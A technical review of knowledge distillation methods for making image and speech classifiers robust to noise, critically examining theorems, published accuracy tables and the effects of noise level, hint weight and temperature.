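Guo and colleagues derive the two terms from a theorem about how much noise it takes to make the student less confident than the teacher. Write $g(x)=s_y(x)-t_y(x)$ for the student's lead in confidence, and assume that it is positive on the clean image. Taking all lengths as Euclidean, as they do in the method itself, the theorem concerns the bound

$$B=\frac{g(x)}{\max_{\|z-x\|\le R}\|\nabla g(z)\|}$$

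where $R$ is the radius of the region around $x$ under consideration. As printed, the theorem claims that every perturbation of length at least $B$ makes the teacher more confident than the student. This is false. Take an input with one pixel, a student whose probability is always 0.7, and a teacher whose probability is $0.6+0.1x$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. At $x=0$ the lead is 0.1 and its slope has size 0.1, so $B=1$. Adding 2 to the pixel raises the teacher's probability to 0.8 and reverses the order, but subtracting 2 lowers it to 0.4 and increases the student's lead.

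The proof establishes the converse. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le R$, the lead can shrink by at most the length of the line times the steepest slope in the region:

$$g(x)-g(x+\delta)=-\int_0^1\nabla g(x+u\delta)\cdot\delta\,du\;\le\;\|\delta\|\max_{\|z-x\|\le R}\|\nabla g(z)\|$$

If the order reverses, $g(x+\delta)$ is negative and the left side exceeds $g(x)$, so $\|\delta\|$ must exceed $B$. Any perturbation shorter than both $B$ and $R$ therefore leaves the student ahead. The method needs this version because raising the lead or reducing the difference between gradients then enlarges the region where the order is guaranteed to hold.

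Even the corrected theorem does not guarantee a correct prediction. Suppose noise lowers the teacher's probability for the correct class from 0.8 to 0.1 and the student's from 0.9 to 0.15. The student's probability is still higher than the teacher's, but both networks are wrong. If the teacher's probability stays above one half, a student with a higher probability must also be right, but the theorem gives no guarantee where the teacher fails. A larger lead over the teacher need not make the student more stable either. Doubling all the student's scores makes it more confident wherever it was already right but does not change its predictions on clean or noisy images.

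Training also differs from the theorem, whose bound depends on the largest gradient difference anywhere in the region. The loss measures this difference only at training images, and on softened probabilities. Guo and colleagues argue that, with a large enough training set, some training image will often lie close to the worst point. That seems unlikely for noise, because the region around a photograph consists mostly of noisy versions of it, and every training image is clean.

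However, the bound is very conservative for random noise. It allows for a perturbation that points exactly along the gradient of the lead $g$, but Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image spreads over 3,072 directions. If the lead is roughly linear near $x$, noise at level $\sigma$ changes it by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla g\|$. The noise would need a typical length of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times the bound to reverse the order in even 16% of draws. A good gradient match at the training image could therefore protect against much more random noise than the theorem guarantees, as long as the network stays close to linear over that distance.

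### The results under noise

Guo and colleagues used the same kind of teacher and 19-layer student as Romero and colleagues, and trained their own method only on clean images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different combinations of training and test noise. Poisson noise simulates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, so its variance grows with brightness.

| Network | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, Gaussian test | Clean training, Poisson test | Gaussian training, Gaussian test | Gaussian training, Poisson test |
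|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (5 layers) | 90.25% | 86.30% | 86.60% | 89.02% | 87.36% |
| Plain distillation | 91.07% | 80.61% | 80.86% | 90.48% | 82.14% |
| FitNets | 91.64% | 82.41% | 82.43% | 90.86% | 86.11% |
| Guo and colleagues | 91.93% | 90.37% | 90.50% | not trained | not trained |

When the students are trained on clean inputs, Gaussian noise lowers accuracy by 10.5 points with plain distillation and 9.2 with FitNets, but only 1.6 with the new loss. The three students share an architecture, so the difference must come from the training. Guo and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds, but with 10,000 test images the sampling error of each accuracy is only about 0.3 points. The new loss's 8-point lead over FitNets is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

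It is harder to say why the method works so well. Matching the teacher's gradients should make the student about as sensitive as the teacher, which loses 4 points. That could explain most of the improvement over FitNets, but not why the student loses less than half as much as the teacher. The margin term might account for the rest, or the student might match the gradients imperfectly in a way that happens to make it less sensitive. The published tables don't include results with only one of the two terms, so it isn't possible to tell which.

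The plainly distilled student does much worse under noise than its teacher, but the results also don't show that plain distillation makes a network more sensitive to noise. The student has 19 layers against the teacher's five and fewer than a third as many weights, and either difference could affect its accuracy under noise. Testing the same 19-layer network trained without a teacher would settle the question, but the noise table doesn't include one. Such a network was hard to train at the time, though Romero and colleagues got one to 88.2% on clean images by using the labels to train its hidden layers directly as well as its output, so some baseline was possible.

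Guo and colleagues left noise out of training because nobody can know in advance what noise a network will be exposed to. If the noise is known, training on it works at least as well as their method. With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, plain distillation reaches 90.48% accuracy and FitNets 90.86%, against 90.37% for the new loss. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, but the results show that noisy training images alone can recover nearly all the accuracy lost to noise. The teacher's architecture, trained without a teacher, also improves from 86.30% to 89.02% when noise is added to its training images.

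Guo and colleagues' argument is stronger when the test noise differs from the training noise. After training on Gaussian noise, plain distillation gets 82.14% under Poisson noise and FitNets gets 86.11%, while the new loss gets 90.50% without training on either kind of noise. For plain distillation, Gaussian training adds 9.9 points under Gaussian noise but only 1.3 under Poisson noise. This is strange, because Poisson noise looks much like Gaussian noise unless the image is very dark, and without noisy training the two were almost equally harmful to every network in the table. The paper doesn't give the noise level for these runs, which makes the result difficult to check, and the claim that noise augmentation fails to generalise depends heavily on it.

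The new loss has a smaller lead, or none, in the other tests. When a black square of 10×10 pixels hides part of each image, the new loss gets 82.15% on CIFAR-10, against 79.71% for FitNets and 81.94% for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, the teacher does slightly better than the new loss, at 55.63% against 55.11%. A method based on gradients should help less here, because gradients describe small changes and a black square changes a few pixels by a large amount. On MNIST, at the strongest noise, accuracy reportedly falls by 7.25 points for plain distillation, 5.65 for the teacher, 3.23 for FitNets and 2.23 for the new loss. FitNets is therefore less sensitive to noise than its teacher on MNIST but more sensitive on CIFAR-10, which is another reason not to generalise from the CIFAR-10 table.

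### Later tests on corrupted images

Later work has mostly tested distilled students on CIFAR-100-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 test images. The corruptions include blur, fog and compression as well as noise, each at five levels of severity. The usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) define in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* as

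$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}$ is a baseline network's. A lower mCE is better. An mCE of 86% means the network makes about 14% fewer errors than the baseline, not that it has an 86% error rate.

Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, because they include the same student trained without a teacher, a baseline missing from the earlier noise table. They used 15 corruptions at the highest severity and three seeds. The names in the table are common families of convolutional networks, with the teacher listed first.

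| Teacher and student | Clean accuracy, no teacher | Clean accuracy, plain distillation | mCE, no teacher | mCE, plain distillation | mCE, FitNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 78.79% | 80.22% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.33% | 74.74% | 95.9% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 71.90% | 73.32% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-40-1 | 71.49% | 73.38% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
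| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 71.10% | 73.68% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V2 | 63.26% | 66.72% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |

Plain distillation lowers the mCE for all six pairs, so there is no sign here that it makes students more fragile. The benefit is small, though. Distillation removes 5% to 9% of the student's errors on clean images, but only about 1% to 2% of its errors on corrupted ones. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, a relative reduction of 1.6% adds at most roughly 1.6 points of accuracy. By this estimate, at least four of the six students gained less accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, so the gap between their clean and corrupted accuracy grew slightly.

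FitNets improves on plain distillation by 0.1 or 0.2 points of mCE, which is no more than the typical variation between seeds. This agrees with the clean results of Sarfraz and colleagues, and it suggests that FitNets had a 1.8-point advantage under Gaussian noise in the older experiment because the students were hard to train. Only three of the usual 15 corruptions are noise, so an average over all of them could hide a larger effect on noise alone, in either direction.

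A poor choice of teacher can make the student worse than having no teacher. Raza and colleagues also tested training the student to imitate an early checkpoint of the teacher. With the first pair, the mCE rose to 90.9%, against 87.0% for the student alone. They attribute this to the features that networks learn early in training, which rely on texture and background. But the student's clean accuracy also fell, from 78.79% to 73.94%, so it may simply have been a worse classifier. Their own method instead pushes the student away from the early checkpoint. It had the lowest mCE on three of the six pairs, but it beat plain distillation by less than a point on each of those and was half a point worse on the second pair.

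A teacher with broader knowledge may help more. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) adds CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to the ordinary teacher. Its student was more accurate on several kinds of corrupted CIFAR-100 images than one trained by ordinary distillation, although both had trained only on clean images. Size alone is a poor guide when choosing such a teacher, since Wang and colleagues found in their benchmark that larger models were not necessarily more robust to corruption.

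## Output hints from clean inputs to noisy ones

Training with a clean-to-noisy output hint penalises the student for reacting to noise, which training on clean images alone does not. On photographs this makes the student far less sensitive to noise, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the teacher, because the main study has no corruption results for a student trained on noise alone. Speech researchers have made that comparison and usually found that the teacher adds a small improvement.

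### One training step

The teacher first learns the task on clean images, and its weights then stay fixed. For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images $x$ with labels $y$. Apply any random cropping or flipping now, so that both networks receive the same crop.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise $\delta$ for every pixel value.
3. Run the teacher on $x$ and compute its probabilities at temperature $\tau$.
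4. Run the student on $x+\delta$. Compute its probabilities at temperature 1 for the label loss and at temperature $\tau$ for the hint.
5. Add the label loss and the hint with their weights.
6. Differentiate the total with respect to the student's weights only, and update them.

The student receives a new noisy version of each photograph in every epoch, while the teacher's output for a given clean image never changes. Without random cropping, one could compute the teacher's outputs once and store them.

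Arani and colleagues call their version Soft Randomization. They published it in 2019 and presented a revised version at a 2021 computer vision conference. Its loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,s(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,D_{KL}\big(s^{\tau}(x+\delta)\,\|\,t^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\tau=4$, so apart from the factor $\tau^2$ the hint counts nine times as much as the labels. The teacher has 40 layers and the student has 16. Training lasts 200 epochs in batches of 128, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls to a fifth of its value after epochs 60, 120 and 150. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ takes ten values from 0.01 to 0.5.

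The researchers trained five teachers, kept the one with the highest test accuracy, and used it to train five students. Choosing the teacher on the test set favours the runs with a teacher, though probably by very little.

### Clean accuracy compared with noise augmentation

At $\sigma=0.05$, Soft Randomization reaches 92.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.14% for noise augmentation, a lead of 0.43 points. The hint's lead is 0.79 points at $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.66 points at $\sigma=0.2$ (84.07% against 83.41%). Plain distillation leads ordinary training by 0.33 points without any noise, so most of the lead at $\sigma=0.05$ could be the usual benefit of distillation.

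The cost of noise grows much faster than the hint's lead. Noise augmentation at $\sigma=0.05$ lowers clean accuracy by 1.81 points, and the hint recovers about a quarter of that. At $\sigma=0.2$ the cost is 10.54 points, and the hint recovers about a sixteenth. On SVHN, noise augmentation has the higher clean accuracy from $\sigma=0.3$ upwards, so the teacher becomes a disadvantage there. (The hint's lead was much larger under adversarial attack, which is a separate test.)

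Both terms of the loss use $x+\delta$, so the student never trains on clean images. This may explain part of its lost accuracy on clean test images.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Arani and colleagues tested the students on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The $\sigma=0$ column in the table shows plain distillation. The corruption rows include only images that the same student classified correctly when clean.

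| Test images | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (all images) | 94.28% | 92.57% | 89.88% | 84.07% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 74.6% | 83.9% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.8% | 84.7% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| Glass blur | 48.8% | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| JPEG compression | 79.9% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Frost | 75.5% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| Fog | 89.3% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 55.9% |
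| Low contrast | 78.0% | 59.1% | 51.5% | 43.3% |

The student learns to tolerate several corruptions it never saw in training, such as glass blur and compression, but gets much worse at fog and low contrast. This is probably because noise at $\sigma=0.2$ shifts a typical pixel value by about 50 of 255 brightness steps, so the student learns to ignore small differences in brightness, which are the only differences in a foggy or low-contrast picture. The appendix to the first version of *Improving Generalization and Robustness with Noisy Collaboration in Knowledge Distillation* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2019) mentions a similar pattern in networks trained on adversarial examples, which cope better with fine-grained disturbances and worse with those that vary slowly across the image.

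The average overstates the benefit of strong noise. A student that gets fewer clean images right is tested on fewer corrupted ones, and it probably drops the hardest images first. Multiplying each corruption figure by clean accuracy undoes this. The result is the share of all test images that the student gets right both when clean and when corrupted:

| Right when clean and when corrupted | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
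|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 corruptions | 70.3% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 40.4% | 78.4% | 86.9% | 82.6% |
| Fog | 84.2% | 70.2% | 59.4% | 47.0% |
| Low contrast | 73.5% | 54.7% | 46.3% | 36.4% |

At $\sigma=0.2$ the average gain over plain distillation shrinks from 12.0 points to 2.5, although the gain under Gaussian noise is still 42 points. This noise level is marginally the best of the four noise levels by the published average, but over all images it is about 5 points worse than 0.05 or 0.1.

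These products slightly understate accuracy on corrupted images, because a student sometimes classifies a corrupted image correctly despite getting the clean version wrong. If that happened for a fifth of the images each student got wrong when clean, the average gain at $\sigma=0.2$ would be about 4.5 points instead of 2.5. For $\sigma=0.2$ to match $\sigma=0.05$, it would have to happen for more than half of them, which is hard to believe.

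All of these gains are relative to distillation without noise. Neither version of the paper includes a comparison with noise augmentation at the same $\sigma$, which would isolate the teacher's effect. One figure in the first version's appendix is captioned as showing results for Gaussian augmentation, but its rows vary the rate of wrong labels instead of $\sigma$.

That figure includes a baseline student trained with neither noise nor a teacher. It averages 74.4% over the 19 corruptions, against 74.6% for plain distillation, and does slightly better under Gaussian noise (45.2% against 42.8%). A teacher without noise therefore adds almost nothing, and nearly all of the 12-point gain appears only once the student's inputs are noisy. Noise augmentation alone seems likely to produce most of that gain, since the expansion for small noise gives the same Jacobian penalty with or without a teacher,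 and noisy training helped a network that had no teacher in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. The teacher might still contribute in combination with noise.

### Parallel recordings in speech recognition

In speech recognition, the clean and noisy inputs can be real recordings. *Large-Scale Domain Adaptation via Teacher-Student Learning* (Li, Seltzer and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to get matching pairs: simultaneously recording a speaker with a near and a distant microphone, replaying clean speech in a noisy room, or digitally mixing noise into clean speech. Both recordings then have the same sounds at the same moments.

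The recogniser cuts speech into short frames and gives each frame probabilities for thousands of senones, which are small units of speech sound. The teacher's probabilities for a clean frame become the student's target for the matching noisy frame. The student can therefore be trained without the expensive transcripts that noise augmentation requires.

Li and colleagues at Microsoft started the student as a copy of the teacher and trained it on the hint alone. Adding labels from transcripts did not improve the results. The table gives word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The first two test sets contain requests to Microsoft's assistant Cortana, and CHiME-3 contains newspaper sentences read aloud in real noisy places.

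| Training | Cortana, original | Cortana, noise added | CHiME-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings with transcripts, 375 hours | 15.62% | 18.80% | 23.16% |
| Noisy recordings with transcripts, 375 hours | 16.58% | 17.34% | 24.51% |
| Clean-to-noisy hint, 375 hours | 15.32% | 16.66% | 23.67% |
| Clean-to-noisy hint, 3,400 hours | 15.17% | 16.11% | 19.89% |

On noisy Cortana speech, training on noise removes 1.46 points of error, and the hint removes another 0.68 on the same recordings. On the original speech, the hint removes 1.26 points, which is more than noise training adds. Some of these "clean" recordings already contained noise, which may explain why the student is more accurate than its teacher on them. Part of the hint's gain on both sets may also come from starting the student as a copy of a trained network, which the paper does not mention doing for the noise-trained model.

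The same student is no better than the clean-trained model on CHiME-3, where the speech, microphones and noise all differ from those in training. Training on nine times as much untranscribed speech helps, and training on parallel recordings from CHiME-3 helps far more, lowering the error rate to 12.99%. Being able to use such recordings without transcripts seems a bigger advantage than having better targets for recordings that could have been transcribed anyway.

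Mošner, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving noise robustness of automatic speech recognition via parallel data*, got similar results at Amazon with music and video sound as the noise. They report only changes relative to the teacher's error rate, but these imply that on 800 hours of speech, a student with the hint made 2.4% fewer errors on simulated noisy speech than a network trained on noise with transcripts, and 2.6% fewer on clean speech. The hint improved clean and noisy recognition about equally, as one would expect if it mainly supplies less variable targets. On recordings made in a real room, using 4,800 hours of speech instead of 800 increased the reduction in errors relative to the teacher from about 7% to 20%. Adding still more speech brought no further gain. Mošner and colleagues suspect that they had run out of different noises, or that the teacher's own mistakes were limiting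 the student.

### Speech systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly take the hint from hidden layers. According to the survey of earlier work in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026), RobustDistiller matches selected intermediate layers and PASE matches the final layer of the speech encoder. Both take their targets from clean speech.

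*DASH* (Baik, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes during training. At several layers, both networks calculate how closely each frame of speech resembles each of 512 typical patterns, and the student is trained so that its similarities on noisy speech match the teacher's on clean speech. This stage takes half an hour and uses about 3,230 hours of speech without transcripts. It is followed by twelve hours of ordinary fine-tuning on transcribed audiobooks. The table gives word error rates. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and babble is the sound of many people talking.

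| First stage | Fine-tuning | No added noise | White noise, 0 dB | Babble, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 2.00% | 15.49% | 19.11% |
| None | Noisy (0 to 15 dB) | 2.07% | 10.89% | 13.78% |
| Clean-to-noisy hint | Clean | 1.99% | 11.89% | 16.48% |
| Clean-to-noisy hint | Noisy (0 to 15 dB) | 1.96% | 10.27% | 13.11% |

Noisy fine-tuning removes about 5 points of error at 0 dB, and the hint removes roughly another 0.6. The hint again cuts errors by a similar proportion, 5% to 6%, on both clean and noisy speech. When fine-tuning uses stronger noise (−5 to 10 dB), the hint makes no difference under white noise at 0 dB and removes only 0.3 points under babble. Baik and colleagues claim that the hint followed by clean fine-tuning tolerates noise better than any model without the hint. In their own results, this is not true at 0 dB, where noisy fine-tuning alone is better by 1.0 points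 under white noise and 2.7 under babble.

The extra speech is another possible explanation for the improvement. The first stage also masks random parts of the audio, and masking without noise gives almost the same error rate on a harder set of audiobooks as masking with noise (4.16% against 4.10%, both after clean fine-tuning). Noise in the first stage therefore adds little to the benefit on speech without added noise. The hint can also fail to help. With a fixed teacher and only the last layer matched, the error rate on the harder set is 4.45%, slightly worse than the 4.40% without the first stage.

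An output hint clearly reduced accuracy in *Listen Like a Teacher* (Tripathi, Menon and colleagues, 2025), which adapts OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. On Hindi speech at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, a student trained on noisy audio and transcripts had a word error rate of 42.77%. Adding the teacher's output probabilities raised it to 46.48%, and the error rate on clean speech rose from 12.77% to 14.61%. The paper reports neither the teacher's own error rate nor the temperature, so the cause could be a weak teacher or a badly chosen temperature.

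Matching the final hidden layers and the decoder's attention (how much weight it gives each part of the audio) barely changed the error rate, which was 42.46% at −10 dB. The error rate fell substantially only when Tripathi and colleagues added a module that combines several encoder layers, reaching 40.74% without a teacher and 38.13% with one. The gain with a teacher is larger under noise than on clean speech, unlike the gains reported by Mošner and Baik. However, the student with a teacher also received a second round of training, and no control run had the same extra training without the hint.

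A teacher that handles noise well is not always the better choice. In *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (2026), a student of HuBERT, a speech network that learns without transcripts, identified the purpose of spoken commands with 96.61% accuracy on clean speech and 94.06% under noise. Both figures are higher than those an earlier study reported with a version of HuBERT trained to resist noise. The paper attributes this to its loss, which penalises noise in the student more strongly when the teacher's features vary more. With a clean-to-noisy output hint, the teacher receives only clean inputs, so its tolerance for noise has no direct effect.

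In the same experiments, in a case like fog and low contrast in photographs, the students trained this way identified singers with only 54.04% accuracy, compared with 68.04% for an earlier distilled version of HuBERT. Their training randomly shifted the pitch of the audio, which teaches a network to ignore pitch, and pitch presumably helps to tell singers apart.

### Choosing the noise level

The best starting point for $\sigma$ is the noise level expected in use. If $\sigma$ is too low, the student remains nearly as sensitive to noise as before. At $\sigma=0.01$, for example, Soft Randomization raises accuracy under Gaussian noise only from 42.8% to 47.4%. If $\sigma$ is too high, clean accuracy falls while the gain under noise levels off, and the student starts to fail on low-contrast images, which a test on noisy images alone would not reveal.

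One should compare noise levels by accuracy on all noisy validation images, with clean accuracy alongside. Counting only images the network classified correctly without noise would favour noise levels that are too high, as in the CIFAR-10 results.

Varying the noise level from one example to the next should reduce the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, because some training examples are then nearly clean. Mošner and colleagues drew signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB, and noise training raised the error rate on clean speech by only 0.7%. Li and colleagues used 5 to 20 dB, and the error rate rose by 6%. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

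### Choosing the hint weight

With a very small hint weight $\alpha$, the method becomes noise augmentation and running the teacher wastes computation. If $\alpha$ is very large, the student copies the teacher's mistakes even where it has correct labels. When the temperature is 1 and the hint is a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities $t$ as the target, the student's overall target is $(1-\alpha)y+\alpha t$, where $y$ is the one-hot label. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class 0.9 and the correct class 0.1. At $\alpha=0.9$, the overall target gives 0.81 to the wrong class and 0.19 to the correct one. The correct class gets the higher target probability only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.56.

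On CIFAR-10 this rarely matters, because a teacher gets nearly all of its own training images right. It matters more if the teacher is weak or has to label new data. Arani and colleagues used a weight of 0.9 throughout, so their results don't show whether another weight would suit noisy inputs better. If the student repeats most of the teacher's mistakes on the training images, the weight is too high.

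### Choosing the temperature

If the temperature is too low, the hint may only repeat the label. In the experiments of Arani and colleagues, nearly all the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1 were close to 0 or 1. If the temperature is too high, too much of the probability goes to irrelevant classes, and this happens at lower temperatures when there are many classes. Suppose one class scores 12 and all the others score 0. At temperature 4, the top class has a probability of 69% if there are 10 classes, but only 0.7% if there are 3,010, the number of senones in the system of Mošner and colleagues, who found that temperature 1 worked best. The table shows changes in word error rate relative to the teacher, so a larger reduction is better.

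| Training on 800 hours | Clean speech | Simulated noise | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and transcripts, no teacher | +0.7% | −15.2% | −4.3% |
| Hint at temperature 1 | −1.9% | −17.2% | −6.8% |
| Hint at temperature 2 | −0.5% | −16.4% | −6.4% |
| Hint at temperature 5 | +1.2% | −13.5% | −2.2% |

At temperature 5, the student does worse than a network trained on noise without a teacher. Mošner and colleagues also tried keeping only the teacher's highest scores and giving the rest practically zero probability. Keeping 20 of the 3,010 scores at temperature 2 improved accuracy, so they used those settings for their larger experiments. Storing only the highest scores also takes much less space.

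Noise is another reason to be cautious about high temperatures. Suppose a very noisy image has a 40% chance of coming from a clean image to which the teacher gives "cat" 99.99%, and a 60% chance of coming from one to which it gives "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%. If the teacher's probabilities are correct, the noisy image has a 46% chance of showing a cat, so "dog" is the better answer. A cross-entropy hint at temperature 1 trains the student to give "cat" 46%. At temperature 4, the student instead learns the average of the softened probabilities, and it gives "cat" 79% when it returns to temperature 1.

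The loss in Soft Randomization goes further still, because it puts the student's probabilities first in the divergence. The student that minimises the hint then has scores equal to the average of the teacher's scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities:

$$z_i(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x)\mid x+\delta=u\big]+\text{constant}$$

This holds at any temperature, and in the example it makes the student assign "cat" a probability of 91%. One very confident teacher output outweighs several moderate ones, so the student predicts the less likely class. The effect requires noise strong enough to make images ambiguous, so it should be negligible at $\sigma=0.05$. It might contribute to the hint's disadvantage on SVHN from $\sigma=0.3$ upwards, though nobody seems to have tested that. Repeating those runs at temperature 1, with the teacher's probabilities first, could easily test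 this.

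## Hidden-layer hints from clean inputs to noisy ones

A hidden-layer hint gives the student thousands of target values per image, while an output hint gives one per class. The student processes the noisy image, the teacher processes the clean one, and the loss penalises the difference between their activations at one or more layers. This worked well on very dark photographs, where the student had few training images. But in simple linear networks the benefit provably disappears if training continues to the minimum of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 it appears only with medium-sized training sets.

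### Photographs taken in the dark

Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, trained networks to classify photographs taken with about one photon per pixel. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that averages one photon per exposure gets none in 37% of exposures. The quanta image sensor counts single photons and adds little electronic noise, but it can't remove this randomness.

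The teacher is an image classifier trained on clean photographs, with fixed weights. The student has the same architecture, plus two layers at the front that convert the raw sensor data into a colour image. Let $u_j(x)$ be the teacher's activations at layer $j$ on the clean image, $v_j(x+\delta)$ the student's on the noisy one, and $N_j$ the number of activations in that layer. The loss is

$$L=H\big(y,s(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\sum_j\frac{1}{N_j}\big\|u_j(x)-v_j(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

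Here $\delta$ stands for simulated photon and sensor noise instead of Gaussian noise. Dividing by $N_j$ prevents the largest layers from dominating the sum. The two networks' layers match in size, so the student doesn't need a regressor like the one in FitNets.

The comparison student has the same architecture and trains on the same noisy images using only the labels, so its training amounts to noise augmentation. The table shows accuracy on simulated dark photographs of ten dog breeds.

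| Network | Photons per pixel | Labels only | Labels and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.25 | 42.1% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 0.25 | 44.3% | 50.0% |

The hint adds 6 to 9 points of accuracy, far more than the gains from output hints on CIFAR-10. The test set has only 479 photographs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, but the gain is similar for all three architectures. Its exact size is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 52.1% for the method at 0.25 photons. Gnanasambandam and Chan also found an advantage on real sensor images, though they had only 30 images per light level, so a single image changes the accuracy by 3.3 points.

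The small training set probably explains much of the gain. The students trained on 1,148 photographs, about 115 per breed. Without the hint, the validation loss fell and then rose while the training loss kept falling, the usual sign of overfitting. With the hint, the training loss was higher but the validation loss stayed low. Early stopping might have given the comparison student some of the same benefit, and the paper doesn't report the epoch at which it evaluated either network. It also doesn't test an output hint, so the results don't show that matching hidden layers was necessary.

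*Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) extends the method to moving scenes. Its student learns from two teachers, one for denoising and one for motion, and reconstructs the image instead of classifying it.

### Why complete training can cancel the hint

When the noise is small, each layer's term in the loss penalises the Jacobian of that layer's activations. A hidden-layer hint therefore penalises the hidden layer's sensitivity to noise, whereas noise augmentation and output hints penalise only the output's sensitivity. But Hong and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks this extra penalty makes little or no difference to the final student.

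A linear network has no activation functions, so its two weight matrices combine into one, $W_2W_1$. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the teacher's matrices. Put the clean training inputs into the columns of $X$, their noisy versions into $\tilde X$ and the labels into $Y$. With squared error, the student minimises

$$\|Y-W_2W_1\tilde X\|^2+\lambda\,\|A_1X-W_1\tilde X\|^2$$

Suppose first that there are at least as many training examples as input values and that the noisy inputs cover every direction. For any target matrix $Z$, the least-squares map from $\tilde X$ to $Z$ is then $ZQ$, where $Q=\tilde X^{\top}(\tilde X\tilde X^{\top})^{-1}$. Labels alone give the student $W_2W_1=YQ$, as long as its hidden layer is wide enough. The hint alone gives $W_1=A_1XQ$. If the teacher fits the clean training labels exactly, then $A_2A_1X=Y$, and placing the teacher's second layer on top of this $W_1$ gives

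$$A_2W_1=A_2A_1XQ=YQ$$

Both parts of the loss therefore reach their minimum together, and the complete student is the same one that training on labels alone would produce. Drawing fresh noise in every epoch doesn't change this, since each new noisy copy adds a column to $\tilde X$ and repeats one in $X$ and $Y$. The minimum loss is usually above zero because no linear map removes the noise completely.

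When there are fewer training examples than values in each input, many students fit the data equally well but respond differently to directions that no training input contains. Gradient descent changes the first layer only by adding multiples of the training inputs, whether the error comes from the labels or from the hint, so it never changes the response in those directions. If the initial weights are small, that response stays close to zero for both students.

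For example, suppose the only training image has two pixels of brightness 1 and the label 2, and noise turns it into $(2,1)$. The teacher's hidden unit averages the pixels, which gives 1 on the clean image, and its output doubles that average. A student that starts near zero can only learn pixel weights in the ratio 2 to 1. A student trained on labels needs combined weights of $(0.8,0.4)$ to output 2 on the noisy image. With the hint, the student's hidden unit must also equal 1 on the noisy image, so its first-layer weights are $(0.4,0.2)$. It then needs a second-layer weight of 2 to match the label, which gives the same combined weights of $(0.8,0.4)$.

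In general, Hong and colleagues show that the two students differ by at most a constant times the size of the initial weights. They assume infinitely small training steps, convergence to a global minimum, a teacher that minimises its own clean training loss, and some technical conditions on the weights. Similar results hold when the teacher's hidden layer is nonlinear, provided the teacher fits the clean training data exactly, but the student must still be linear.

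### Early stopping

The theorems describe the end of training, so the hint can still make a difference along the way. Up to a constant factor, each step of gradient descent changes the first layer by

$$W_2^{\top}(Y-W_2W_1\tilde X)\tilde X^{\top}+\lambda\,(A_1X-W_1\tilde X)\tilde X^{\top}$$

When the weights start near zero, $W_2$ makes the label part tiny, while the hint part acts at full strength. The first layer can then learn the teacher's features before the labels have much effect, and stopping early preserves some of that difference. A weight penalty or another regulariser can also preserve it, because the student then no longer minimises the label and hint terms exactly.

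Hong and colleagues tested early stopping on nonlinear networks with 500 inputs and 20,000 hidden ReLU units. The teacher generated the labels. The inputs had variance 1 and the noise had $\sigma=0.5$. For every hint weight they tried, test error was lowest before the end of training. At the best hint weight, the early-stopped student also had a lower test error than an early-stopped student without a hint. This comparison matters more because early stopping helps against overfitting with or without a teacher. It slightly favours the hint, because the researchers used test error to choose the hint weight as well as the stopping point.

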